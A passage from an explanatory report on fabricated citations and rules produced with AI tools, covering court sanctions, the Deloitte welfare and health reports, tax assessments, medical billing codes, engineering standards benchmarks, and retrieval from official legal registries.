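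The number of new decisions appears to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200.

Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier periods. Charlotin has had much longer to find decisions from the first quarter than from the third. A decision can also come months after the filing it concerns, so the figures are a poor guide to what lawyers are filing now.

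Even if the decline is real, sanctions may not be the cause. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which fits the finding that the strongest models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations and misstatements attributed to real cases. Such a shift would reduce the number of decisions even if the share of faulty briefs stayed the same.

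Sanctions appear not to have deterred some lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and judges criticized one of them in four cases within 30 days, though he may have filed all the documents before the first ruling. Wilson agreed to pay her fine at $250 a month but had paid nothing by the time of her disciplinary hearing. These examples cover only lawyers whom sanctions did not stop, and the database does not include lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations.

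Counting published decisions cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models. A researcher would need to sample ordinary filings, check every citation and compare courts that punish heavily with similar courts that don't. The record does show that penalties alone did not stop lawyers from filing fabricated cases while the available tools still produced them often.

Professional discipline also can't reach people without a licence, who account for 59% of the US entries. Courts can fine them, but the fines are often small. In May 2026 an Ohio appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $100 for citing five fabricated cases. The litigant had used the chatbot DeepSeek.

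## Invented authorities in tax, consulting, health billing and government work

False citations in court filings come to light because an opponent or a judge looks them up. Most professional work has no opponent to check it. Clients read a consultant's report to act on it, and a taxpayer who receives an assessment may not be able to afford to challenge it. One consulting report, which Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025, is unusually well documented because officials later released their emails about it under freedom of information law.

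### The Australian welfare report

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that suspends or cuts the welfare payments of job seekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In December 2024 the employment department hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the system was working as the law and policy intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report on 4 July.

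Emails and tables released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that these documents contained most of the kinds of error found in court filings. The worst was an invented quotation in the Final Report's summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about "Robodebt", an earlier scheme that used averaged income data to claim debts from welfare recipients. The report quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, at paragraphs 25 and 26, that "the burden rests on the decision-maker". The judge's name is Davies, her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation does not appear in them.

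A second quotation from the case was real but came from paragraph 9, not paragraph 30. Deloitte also cited the case in three places as [2021] FCA 1019, which is the number of an unrelated migration dispute.

Both documents cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which do not exist. The Final Report cited two nonexistent books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar, one of them six times with various page ranges. It also cited a nonexistent article by another academic, Carolyn Adams. A speech was attributed to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that seems to combine two people, since officials found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

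One error may have been a misattribution. Deloitte cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a recommendation about software design. The journalist who raised the problem said the real article argues against rigid conditions on welfare, while Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and misguided.

### Who noticed the errors

Officials had looked at the footnotes before publication. Three days before delivery, one of them emailed Deloitte a list of 12 problems, all broken links or badly placed page numbers. The official described these as initial formatting issues, so there may have been other reviews, but the false citations were still in the report when the department published it.

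An academic outside the government, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Rudge, found the suspicious sources and told a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review*. On 22 August the journalist asked the department about four of them. Crawford had already confirmed to the journalist that two books attributed to her did not exist.

Deloitte replied the same evening that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist wrote again, this time about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report.

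The department also went through both documents footnote by footnote. Its table marks more than 40 entries for review in the Final Report alone. Many of the problems were minor, such as a misspelled name or an outdated edition, but they also included the nonexistent sections of the Act, which neither of the journalist's enquiries had mentioned.

Even this careful check of more than 140 footnotes was inconsistent. The Final Report gave the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in five footnotes, but the table flags the mistake in only three and marks the other two as accurate.

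### What Deloitte admitted, corrected and repaid

In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte confirmed that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI program, at the end of the project. The team used them to shorten an existing summary of the *Amato* case, and to "complete and format citations" from a source list and draft footnotes. The firm said that its staff had been trained to check output against source materials and that their review had caught some errors but not all.

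Completing a citation means supplying whatever is missing, so a model may guess. Nobody treated either task as risky, perhaps because both sound clerical. The letter does not say exactly how the invented quotation arose. The AI program is the likely source, since the team had put that passage through it, though the earlier summary could already have contained the error.

The government had agreed to a different use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the welfare system's computer code. In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract price, and Deloitte refunded it.

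In its first corrections, on 22 August, Deloitte proposed replacing all six references to the invented Crawford book with one real book chapter that she had co-written, cited without page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner. A footnote is supposed to show where the writer found support for a statement, and a real source by the same author, found afterwards, does not show that. These substitutions resemble the ones that the Ninth Circuit later held against a lawyer in *LNU*.

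A fuller review under Deloitte's chief risk officer led to a new version on 26 September. In that version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the *Amato* summary quotes the judge's actual paragraph 9, and a footnote to sections 42AC to 42Z replaces the nonexistent sections. Deloitte told officials that it had used no AI in this review, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

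The new version still had at least one apparent slip. It cites section 42F(2)(d) for a delegate's decision about non-compliance, but its own timeline gives section 42AF(2)(d) for that kind of penalty. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department published a third version on 3 February 2026.

The public disclosure of AI use was also incomplete. In its account of the changes, Deloitte said the September version included a new note about the agreed code-analysis tool, but it mentioned no such note about ChatGPT and MyAssist, the programs it had blamed for the false citations.

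Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the main findings, because they rested on interviews and on a comparison of 368 business rules with the system's code, in which only 83 rules fully met the test. It is less plausible for the general discussion of administrative law, where the citations were much of the evidence. The firm's chief executive apologised in October, and Deloitte (2025) conceded in its letter that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

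Nobody lost a licence or faced a professional regulator over the report, as far as the released papers show. The client's main remedy was to ask for a refund. Consultants do not seal reports the way engineers seal drawings. In the September version, Deloitte states that it had not independently verified its sources unless it said so, and that nobody should rely on the report as legal advice.

### Other consulting and policy reports

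Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem in Newfoundland and Labrador. In May 2025 the province published the firm's Health Human Resources Plan, which projects staffing needs for 21 health occupations over ten years. HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports that the 526-page plan cost $1.6 million and cited at least four research papers that do not exist. The Independent, a local news outlet, uncovered the false citations that November.

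Fortune (2025) reports that the plan used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One invented article was supposedly about the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, according to CTV News. Research papers have no legal force, but these, much like a cited rule, gave the government a reason to accept a recommendation.

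The evidence about AI's role is less detailed here than in Australia. Deloitte Canada denied in a statement that AI had written the plan but acknowledged using it to support a small number of citations, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*. The firm stood by its recommendations. The province asked it to review the entire document, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*.

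In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, denied what it said about their use of AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, GPTZero said the claims were AI hallucinations. The denials are good evidence that the claims were false, but GPTZero's explanation is an inference, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI-detection software.

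In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described fabricated citations and footnotes in several PwC reports published between 2024 and 2026. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an accusation that one Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Firms publish such research largely to promote themselves, so a false citation in it may do less direct harm than one in a government-commissioned report.

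Governments have also made this error in their own documents. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or semi-official documents. In the United States, a federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations to sources that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Crosscheck adds that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence. The judge's finding doesn't by itself show that AI invented them.

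### Tax: false citations from both sides

Taxpayers were among the first people to put invented decisions before a tribunal. In *Harber v HMRC*, a UK case from 2023, Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty for failing to notify the tax authority of a capital gains liability. She submitted summaries of nine invented decisions in which taxpayers with a reasonable excuse had won. Harber said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them, and she accepted that AI might have been involved. The tribunal concluded that AI had been involved and that she had not known the cases were false.

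In an Indian case, the tax office made the error. In March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses returns online without meeting the taxpayer, set the income of KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees, although the company had declared 30.9 million. The Bombay High Court set the assessment aside on 6 October 2025, in a judgment reproduced in TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025).

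About 91% of the increase came from loans from the company's directors. The tax officer had added the highest balance of these loans to the company's income, including money already owed at the start of the year. To justify including that opening balance, the officer cited three court decisions that do not exist. According to the company's lawyer, real decisions from several High Courts, including this one, hold the opposite.

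The judges evidently suspected AI, since they warned officials not to rely blindly on its results and told the tax office to show where the decisions had come from. But the department's lawyer admitted only that the references were "an error", and the judgment does not identify any program. A news agency report carried by ThePrint nevertheless called the cases "AI-generated".

The company also won for reasons other than the false citations. The officer had claimed that a supplier never answered an enquiry, when the supplier had sent about 100 pages confirming its sales. The officer had also made the addition for the loans without warning the company or giving it the calculation. The court sent the case back for a new assessment without deciding whether any tax was due.

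An official's invented authority is in one respect worse than a taxpayer's, because it can take effect before a court or tribunal has checked it. Harber's false cases could not change her tax bill unless the tribunal accepted them. The assessment against KMG Wires came with a demand for payment and a penalty notice, and the company had to go to court to remove them. A smaller taxpayer might have paid, assuming that the tax office had the law right.

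The court ordered the officer to give the company at least seven days' notice to respond before relying on any decisions in the new assessment. The company has a strong reason to look up the citations, and the notice gives it time to do so before the assessment takes effect.

If a private tax adviser's memo cites an invented exemption, the client is unlikely to look it up, and the tax authority may never see the memo. The mistake may surface only in an audit years later, by which time the client could owe interest and penalties.

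### Medical billing codes

Medical billing should be the easiest place to catch an invented identifier. American doctors and hospitals describe each diagnosis with a code from the ICD-10-CM list, which the government updates at least once a year. For many procedures they use CPT codes, which the American Medical Association publishes. A code that is not on the list for the date of treatment is invalid, and software can reject the bill before anyone reads it.

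On American medical bills, the code E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications. E11.7 is not a valid American code, although it appears in the World Health Organization's international version of the list. A model that has learned from both versions could produce it, but a lookup would catch the mistake. E10.9 is valid, but it means type 1 diabetes. If it appears on the bill of a patient with type 2, a lookup won't catch the error, so someone has to compare the code with the patient's record.

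The best-known test of models on these codes is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush and colleagues collected more than 27,000 different codes used over a year at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They gave four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B) the official description of each code and asked for the code.

GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM descriptions, 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM descriptions (the older American diagnosis list) and 49.8% of the CPT descriptions. Some wrong answers were close in meaning to the right ones, while others were too general or fabricated. The models generally did better on codes that were short or frequently used, as one would expect of arbitrary facts.

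These models are several generations old, and the strongest current ones would probably do much better, judging by their results on Thai statutes. The models had to remember codes that human coders look up, which made the test harder than real billing. But they were also given the official description, while a coder has to work out the diagnosis from a doctor's notes, so a high score would not show that a model bills patients correctly.

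Because billing codes come from a complete list, automatic checks can remove nearly all nonexistent codes, so the remaining errors are mostly real codes applied to the wrong patient or treatment. Software could check citations to legislation in a similar way where a government publishes all its provisions in searchable form. Checking Deloitte's footnotes against Australian legislation would have immediately exposed sections 42UC to 42UO as nonexistent.

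### How these errors came to light

The people who exposed the errors were mostly outsiders with special knowledge or something to lose.

| Document | False material | Evidence of AI use | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare report, 2025 | Invented quotation, provisions, books and article; wrong case number | Confirmed by Deloitte | An academic alerted a journalist |
| Newfoundland health plan, 2025 | At least four invented papers | Deloitte acknowledged some use for citations | A local news outlet investigated |
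| Indian tax assessment, 2025 | Three invented decisions | Inferred by the court | The taxpayer challenged it |
| KPMG report, 2026 | Untrue claims about real organisations | Inferred by a detection company | The organisations denied the claims |
| US teen pregnancy policy, 2026 | Nonexistent sources | Not shown by the judge's finding | A federal judge ruled on the policy |

In Australia, even the government's procurement officials learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a Greens press release about a Senate hearing.

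Invented rules are probably underrepresented among these cases, as they are in court records. An author can say that she never wrote a book, and a bank can deny a claim about itself, but nobody is in a similar position to object to a false section number. In the Australian report, the invented books led to a public complaint within two months, while the department found the invented sections in its own check.

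The number of errors in the first complaint is also a poor guide to the total. The journalist first asked about four sources, but the full check flagged ten times as many entries, most of them less serious. The Newfoundland figure of "at least four" papers may be low for the same reason.

Every document in the table was either public or open to challenge by the person it affected. Most compliance memos, tax opinions and internal audit reports are neither, and their readers are usually clients who hired an expert because they did not know the rules. An invented rule in such a document may be discovered if it leads to a bad result, but one that supports a correct conclusion might never be. The false quotation in the Australian report supported a correct conclusion, since the real judge had also held that a debt needs evidence.

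## Invented clauses in building codes and engineering standards

Engineering specifications and design reports cite standards throughout, and most are private. A wrong number in one of them can change what a contractor buys and what an inspector looks for. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI introduces such errors. No published test appears to count the clauses that models invent and attribute to building codes or engineering standards, and there are hardly any documented incidents.

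### How engineers cite standards

A full citation to a standard names the issuing body, the number, the part, the edition and the clause. *A waypoint based approach to visibility in performance based fire safety design* (2024) lists "ISO 16732-1:2012" among its references. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, 16732 is its standard on fire risk assessment, 1 is the general part and 2012 is the edition. An engineer who relies on a single requirement would add the clause number.

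The same list includes ISO 16733-1, which covers how to select fire scenarios for a design. The two standards both concern fire safety engineering and their numbers differ by one digit, so someone who looked up the wrong one would find a real standard on a plausible subject.

A building code citation also has to reflect local amendments. A city that adopts the International Building Code may delete sections, rewrite them or add its own, so the same section number can have different text in neighboring cities. A chatbot could quote the international code perfectly and still misstate the local rule.

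A code's title can also mislead. Hong Kong's main fire code is still called the *Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011*, but *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 version. In South Korea, a 2022 reform split the National Fire Safety Code into a performance code and a technical code. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that search engines often rank pages about the old code highest and that models trained on older text often cite obsolete standards, but it gives no figure for how often.

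In *Calculation models*, the London-based Institution of Structural Engineers tells members to ask chatbots for section, clause and equation numbers. These make an answer easier to check, but asking for citations increased fabrication in Naboulsi's experiments.

### The insulation specification

The insulation trade body NIA tested an AI-generated specification for a chilled-water system running at 44°F (about 7°C) in a conditioned interior space. The prompt asked for the material, applicable ASTM standards, thickness, vapor retarder and jacketing (the outer covering). Members of NIA's technical committee reviewed the answer and found a problem in every line.

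| Line in the draft | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric foam "per ASTM C534-19" | The standard covers both sheets and tubes, and the line doesn't say which | Procurement: a supplier could offer either and meet the wording |
| One inch thick for all pipes up to four inches | ASHRAE 90.1, an American energy standard for buildings, may require more | Installation: the contractor follows the specification and breaks the code |
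| Vapor retarder "per ASTM C921" | C921 covers jacketing materials and sets no vapor retarder criteria for this foam | Procurement: a supplier can prove compliance with C921 without proving that the product keeps moisture out |
| "SSL" jacket, with no performance figure | Nothing limits how much water vapor may pass through | Inspection: nobody can say whether the installed jacket is good enough |

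The two vapor retarder errors matter because moisture from warm indoor air condenses on cold pipes. Engineers limit this by specifying a maximum permeability, typically 0.02 perms (a unit of water vapor transmission) for cold pipes. Before buying materials, the contractor sends the engineer product data for approval, called a submittal. Without a specified maximum, the engineer has nothing to compare the data with. If the engineer later insists on a better jacket, the contractor can reasonably ask for more money.

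The thickness line is probably the most dangerous, even though it cites no standard. It gives a definite figure that everyone can follow, and NIA warns that it could pass a submittal review. A reviewer who looked up every standard in the draft would miss this error unless they also calculated the thickness for the project.

NIA's correction seems to contain an error too. NIA says pipe insulation should be Type II under C534, but manufacturers' data sheets normally list tubes as Type I and sheets as Type II. An engineer who copied the correction without checking the standard could order sheets for a pipe.

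This is one answer from an unnamed chatbot. NIA published a condensed version, so the original may have included some of the missing details, but it still cited C921 for the wrong subject. NIA also warns that AI tools invent association standards, though it gives no example. It notes that engineers have long reused 20-year-old specifications without understanding them, so a wrong standard number doesn't show that AI wrote the document.

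### Tests on fire codes

Qiu and colleagues come closest to measuring invented clauses. They tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code with 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open-ended ones. GPT-5 drafted candidate questions, which two architects and a fire engineer reviewed.

When the prompt mentioned Hong Kong, multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 66% for a small DeepSeek model to 90% for Grok-4, which could search the web. When the prompt didn't name a jurisdiction, Grok-4's accuracy fell to 83.75% and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 86% to 81.25%. Engineers who leave out the location may therefore get an answer based on another place's rules. But these scores don't measure fabrication, because the models only had to pick the right option.

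For the open-ended questions, registered architects and fire engineers rated answers from four proprietary model versions and one small open-weight model. They gave 100% to a fully accurate answer, 80% to one that cited a real but irrelevant clause, 60% to one that left out critical information and 30% to one with fabricated content. The models' average scores ranged from 57% to 66%.

These averages can't be turned into a fabrication rate because Qiu and colleagues did not publish how often the raters chose each label. An average of 65% could mean that half the answers were perfect and half contained fabrications, or that a quarter cited irrelevant clauses, three quarters left something out and no answer fabricated anything. The prompt also did not ask for clause numbers, and the sample reference answers contain none, so many answers may have had no clause to check.

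The scale penalises misattribution lightly, which is probably the main error strong models make on statutes. An answer that cites the wrong clause loses only 20 points, half as many as one that omits something important. The ratings are also uncertain. The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed strongly, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways.

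The Korean benchmark, SearchFireSafety, instead tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a provision it needs. Korean fire rules run from an act through two levels of decree and rule down to technical standards, and one document often relies on a definition in another. For example, a floor may need sprinklers if it counts as "windowless", meaning that its qualifying openings total no more than one thirtieth of the floor area. The fire decree that sets this limit relies on a decree under the Building Act for how to measure floor area.

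Chae and colleagues used such links to generate 3,395 multiple-choice questions that require two provisions. They tested five models with both provisions and then with only one, and included "cannot be answered" among the options. The models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly when they had both provisions. When they had only one, GPT-4o correctly chose "cannot be answered" 72% of the time, and the other four models did so 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal text made two of the models more accurate when they had both provisions, but worse at recognizing that a question could not be answered when they had one.

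Extra training had a similar side effect in the Canadian experiment. But Chae and colleagues did not ask the models to cite anything, so the failures are unsupported answers rather than invented clauses. Some of those answers may have been true, because a model that chose the correct way to measure floor area based on its training still failed the question. This scoring is arguably right for a design report, because a reader can't check a requirement against a document the model never had.

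The benchmark also contains 876 real questions that people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the officials' answers. The researchers used these to test document search, not the models' citations.

### Power systems and other engineering tests

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electrical power systems for *PS-HalluBench* and put them to ten models without tools. The benchmark does not test standards, although its full title includes the word "hallucination". Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and initially agreed on 97.85%.

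| Type of question (40 of each) | Correct answers, all models | Correct answers, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a quantity or finding the best design | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Saying which parts of a network connect | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Finding breaches of operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| Judging whether a premise is true | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Recognising whether there is enough information | 58.75% | 87.5% |

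The overall score of 39.35% poorly reflects the performance of the best tools, because six of the ten models have 12 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% overall, and newer models have since replaced it. A wrong voltage or a missed overload is a serious engineering error but not a fabricated authority, so the benchmark's 60% failure rate does not measure how often AI invents electrical rules.

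Thirty of the study's questions about connections do bear on recall, because they required knowledge of the IEEE test systems, which are published model grids that researchers use as common examples. GPT-5.4 answered 63.3% of these correctly from memory and 96.7% when given the verified connection data. The connections in a published grid are arbitrary facts, much like the wording of a clause, so a similar gap between memory and lookup seems likely for standards.

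No public test appears to cover invented clauses in electrical codes. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, ElecBench, which includes a test of whether models recognise fictional engineering concepts in power-grid dispatch. A similar test could use fictional clause numbers.

Work on structural codes and ISO standards has mostly aimed at building tools. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a design system whose knowledge base holds two standards, and reports that hallucination is "suppressed but not eliminated". *ArgRE* (2026) drafts requirements for products such as self-driving cars. It compares each requirement with a collection of texts that includes the vehicle electronics safety standard ISO 26262, and flags the requirement if no passage is similar enough. This check could miss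 a requirement that closely follows a real clause but changes a number.

Other benchmarks have "standards" or "construction" in their titles but measure different skills. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) has models review standards for faults such as a vague scope or a misused "shall". *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can read construction drawings and coordinate information across sheets.

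Experts marked invented citations in AI answers about a related field, life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) found invented citations in answers from most of the models it tested, at rates that reached double digits. Models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had none, but the sample was too small to show more than that their true rates were probably below about 10%. The citations were also not specifically to clauses.

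None of these tests checks every citation against the actual rules, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues did for Thai law. An equivalent test for engineering would need the full text of the standards, many of which are copyrighted and sold. The best available statement about how often models invent code content is therefore a professional opinion from IStructE, which warns that a model will "often" produce equations that are not in the design code and tells engineers to keep a copy of the code at hand. The same guidance lists "non-existent clauses" among the known failures, but ChatGPT wrote that list when asked about its own reliability. IStructE says it verified the answer.

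### Documented incidents

The best-documented engineering incident involves an expert report. In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Residents sued 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the factory's gas detection system. 3M paid its expert witness, Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering, $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

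Before the trial, a lawyer for the plaintiffs found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. The deposition of Autenrieth, 3M's expert, stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages. He had asked the chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Koebler, 2026, *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*). He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. 3M tried to disqualify him, and the plaintiffs called him to testify about his use of AI. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal.

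It is unclear whether this case involves fabricated authority. "Citation overlay" suggests references added to a finished text, but Plagiarism Today does not say what the overlay cited and mentions no invented standard. The case is still the only one on the engineers' page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI.

NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in August 2026 because the expert's report cited academic articles that AI had made up. The invented sources were not codes or standards.

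Reporting schemes for engineers have produced no closer example. CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) is a British scheme to which professionals confidentially report structural and fire safety concerns. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) explains that the scheme publishes these reports anonymously. The Building Safety Regulator made CROSS the official voluntary reporting system in 2025, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE).

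In April 2026, CROSS described a steel section with wrong data in the database of a structural analysis program (CROSS, 2026), and it has also covered the risks of outdated design software. It appears to have published no report about a clause or standard that AI invented. Because CROSS accepts reports about software, this absence is weak evidence that such errors are uncommon or that engineers have not recognised them.

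No confirmed case has emerged from disciplinary decisions or permit offices either. Plevris and Hosamo's *Responsible AI in structural engineering* discusses the ethics of AI through eight case studies, but they are fictional and so are not evidence that AI has invented clauses in real engineering work.

### Why there are so few known cases

One possible explanation is that the errors are rare. Invented Thai statutes are now rare in the strongest models' answers, though the same may not be true of standards. Engineers also have plenty of opportunity to encounter such errors, since IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists finding relevant codes and standards as one way they use AI. Rarity better explains the lack of invented standards than the lack of misattributions such as ASTM C921.

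Plan checkers, the officials who review a design before construction, probably stop some errors. ICE describes a 2016 CROSS case in which a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in design software. A checker who finds a wrong clause can ask the engineer to correct it without the public ever hearing about it. However, plan checkers mainly compare a design with the building code, so they may have no reason to look up the ASTM number for a pipe covering.

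Privacy is a stronger explanation. A specification usually goes only to the client, the contractor and perhaps a permit office. They all want the building finished, and none would gain much from publishing a citation error. In the Houston case, the ChatGPT logs became public only because people had died and the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand them.

When an engineer is disciplined, the published decision may not state how the document at issue was produced. *Final Order GEORGE FREIJO, PE* (2026), from the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE), concerns sealed fire alarm designs that were "materially deficient". FBPE's *Final Order DANIEL C. PETERS, PE* concerns a signed report that misstated high-water levels. The board's summaries give the defect, the rule broken and the penalty, but not the tools used. Nothing in them suggests that either engineer used AI, but a similar summary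 of an AI error might not mention AI.

Engineers' sources also draw complaints for reasons other than AI fabrication. A consulting engineer in Florida has spent three years filing complaints about insurance damage reports that he says rest on false conclusions or irrelevant research, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Board Drafting Rules That Could Stem Bogus Engineering Reports in Claims* (2026). A board can decide whether the research supports a report without asking whether a chatbot found it.

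A wrong citation may also do no visible harm. A contractor who regularly insulates chilled-water pipes might install a suitable vapor retarder even if the specification cites the wrong standard. If the contractor follows the specification instead, moisture damage can take years to appear, and by then the owner is more likely to blame the workmanship than the citation.

Private documents and the failure to record AI use probably explain most of the gap, because they would hide these errors even if they were common. Only an audit could rule out the possibility that the errors are rare. Public construction projects would be a good place to start, since governments often publish the specifications for bidders. Researchers could check every standard number and clause in a sample from recent years, then do the same for specifications written before ChatGPT to see how many errors engineers made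 without it.

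## Retrieving rules from official registries

A model can work from the text of a rule in its prompt instead of relying on its training data. In *Cork v Smith*, an AI program fabricated wording for Rule 12.37(5), but after Lawyer A pasted in the official text, it correctly stated that the rule contained no express release power. Retrieval grounding automates this step by having software fetch the source text before the model answers. It works best for legislation, which governments usually publish in full. Standards bodies often sell their texts instead, so the software may not have access to them.

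### From a question to a quotation

A retrieval system handling the court's question in that case would have taken five steps:

1. Turn the question into an identifier or a search. "Rule 12.37(5)" is an identifier, while "Can the court release a liquidator?" needs a search.
2. Fetch the matching provisions from the registry.
3. Select the version in force on the date that matters.
4. Pass the text to the model, labelled with its identifier and date, and tell the model to answer only from that text.
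5. Copy any quotation from the fetched text instead of having the model write it.

At the last step, a model may misquote a rule with the text in its prompt, a risk designers can easily overlook. In the Canadian experiment with two small models, software could not trace about a fifth of the quotations even when the models had the statute. A safer design has the model identify the sentence to quote, such as the first sentence of paragraph (5), and ordinary software copy it. The wording then can't change, although the quotation may still mislead if it omits an exception in the next paragraph.

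Software can also choose the right version of a rule more reliably than a model can. In their Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a program to discard every text not in force on the date of the court's decision, so the model never had to choose between versions. Someone still has to supply the right date. In a lawsuit it is often the date of the events in dispute, and for a building it may be the date of the permit application.

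### Search by similarity and lookup by identifier

Many retrieval systems search by meaning. Software splits the rules into passages, called chunks, and an "embedding" model converts each chunk into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way and scores each chunk against it:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here q₁ to qₙ are the numbers for the question and p₁ to pₙ are the numbers for the chunk. The system passes the highest-scoring text to the model. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, used chunks of up to 1,000 tokens that never crossed section boundaries. Their system retrieved the five highest-scoring chunks and gave the model the full section containing each.

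This kind of search doesn't need a rule number, and it can match a question about freeing someone from liability with a provision about "release". But some chunk always scores highest, even if the rule the user wants does not exist. A search for the invented release power would probably return the real rules on block transfers, and a model might then attribute the power to one of them. This kind of search is also poor at distinguishing rules with nearly the same wording, such as two versions of one section or two states' copies of a model law.

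Exact lookup by identifier finds a rule only if the user already has its number. It returns no match for a nonexistent number, such as section 42UC in the Australian welfare report, but it does return a match for a real number cited for the wrong subject, such as ASTM C921 in the insulation specification. A well-designed system therefore uses search to find candidates, then looks up each identifier to confirm it and fetch the full text.

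Keyword search, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, is still competitive with embedding models. In Hariri and Ho's tests, models answered 64.8% of yes/no questions correctly with keyword search and 67.9% with the best embedding model.

### What software can look up

Several large collections of law are free to search. An API, in the table below, is an interface through which software can request data.

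| Source | Contents | Past versions | Access for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| legislation.gov.uk | UK Acts and statutory instruments | Many provisions as they stood on dates back to 1991; some instruments only as first made | Free API, with a web address for each provision |
| eCFR | US federal regulations | Dates back to January 2017 | Free API |
| GovInfo | US Code, annual Code of Federal Regulations, Federal Register | Annual regulations back to 1996 | Free API and bulk downloads |
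| EUR-Lex | EU treaties, legislation and court decisions | Dated consolidated texts of amended laws | Free data services |
| CanLII | Canadian legislation and decisions, federal and provincial | Earlier versions of much of the legislation | API for catalogue data, not full text |
| CourtListener | US court decisions | Not applicable | API with citation lookup |

The first four are government services. CanLII and CourtListener are nonprofit collections that republish law from other sources, so neither is an official registry. CourtListener also has gaps, which can make a real case look invented.

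The most convenient text on a government site may not be the official one. The eCFR is more current than the annual Code but is an unofficial compilation. EUR-Lex's consolidated texts combine a law with its amendments but have no legal effect, so a lawyer who needs the authentic wording must consult the Official Journal. Legislation.gov.uk displays a notice when editors have not yet applied an amendment. A system that retrieves the text without the notice could present outdated law as current.

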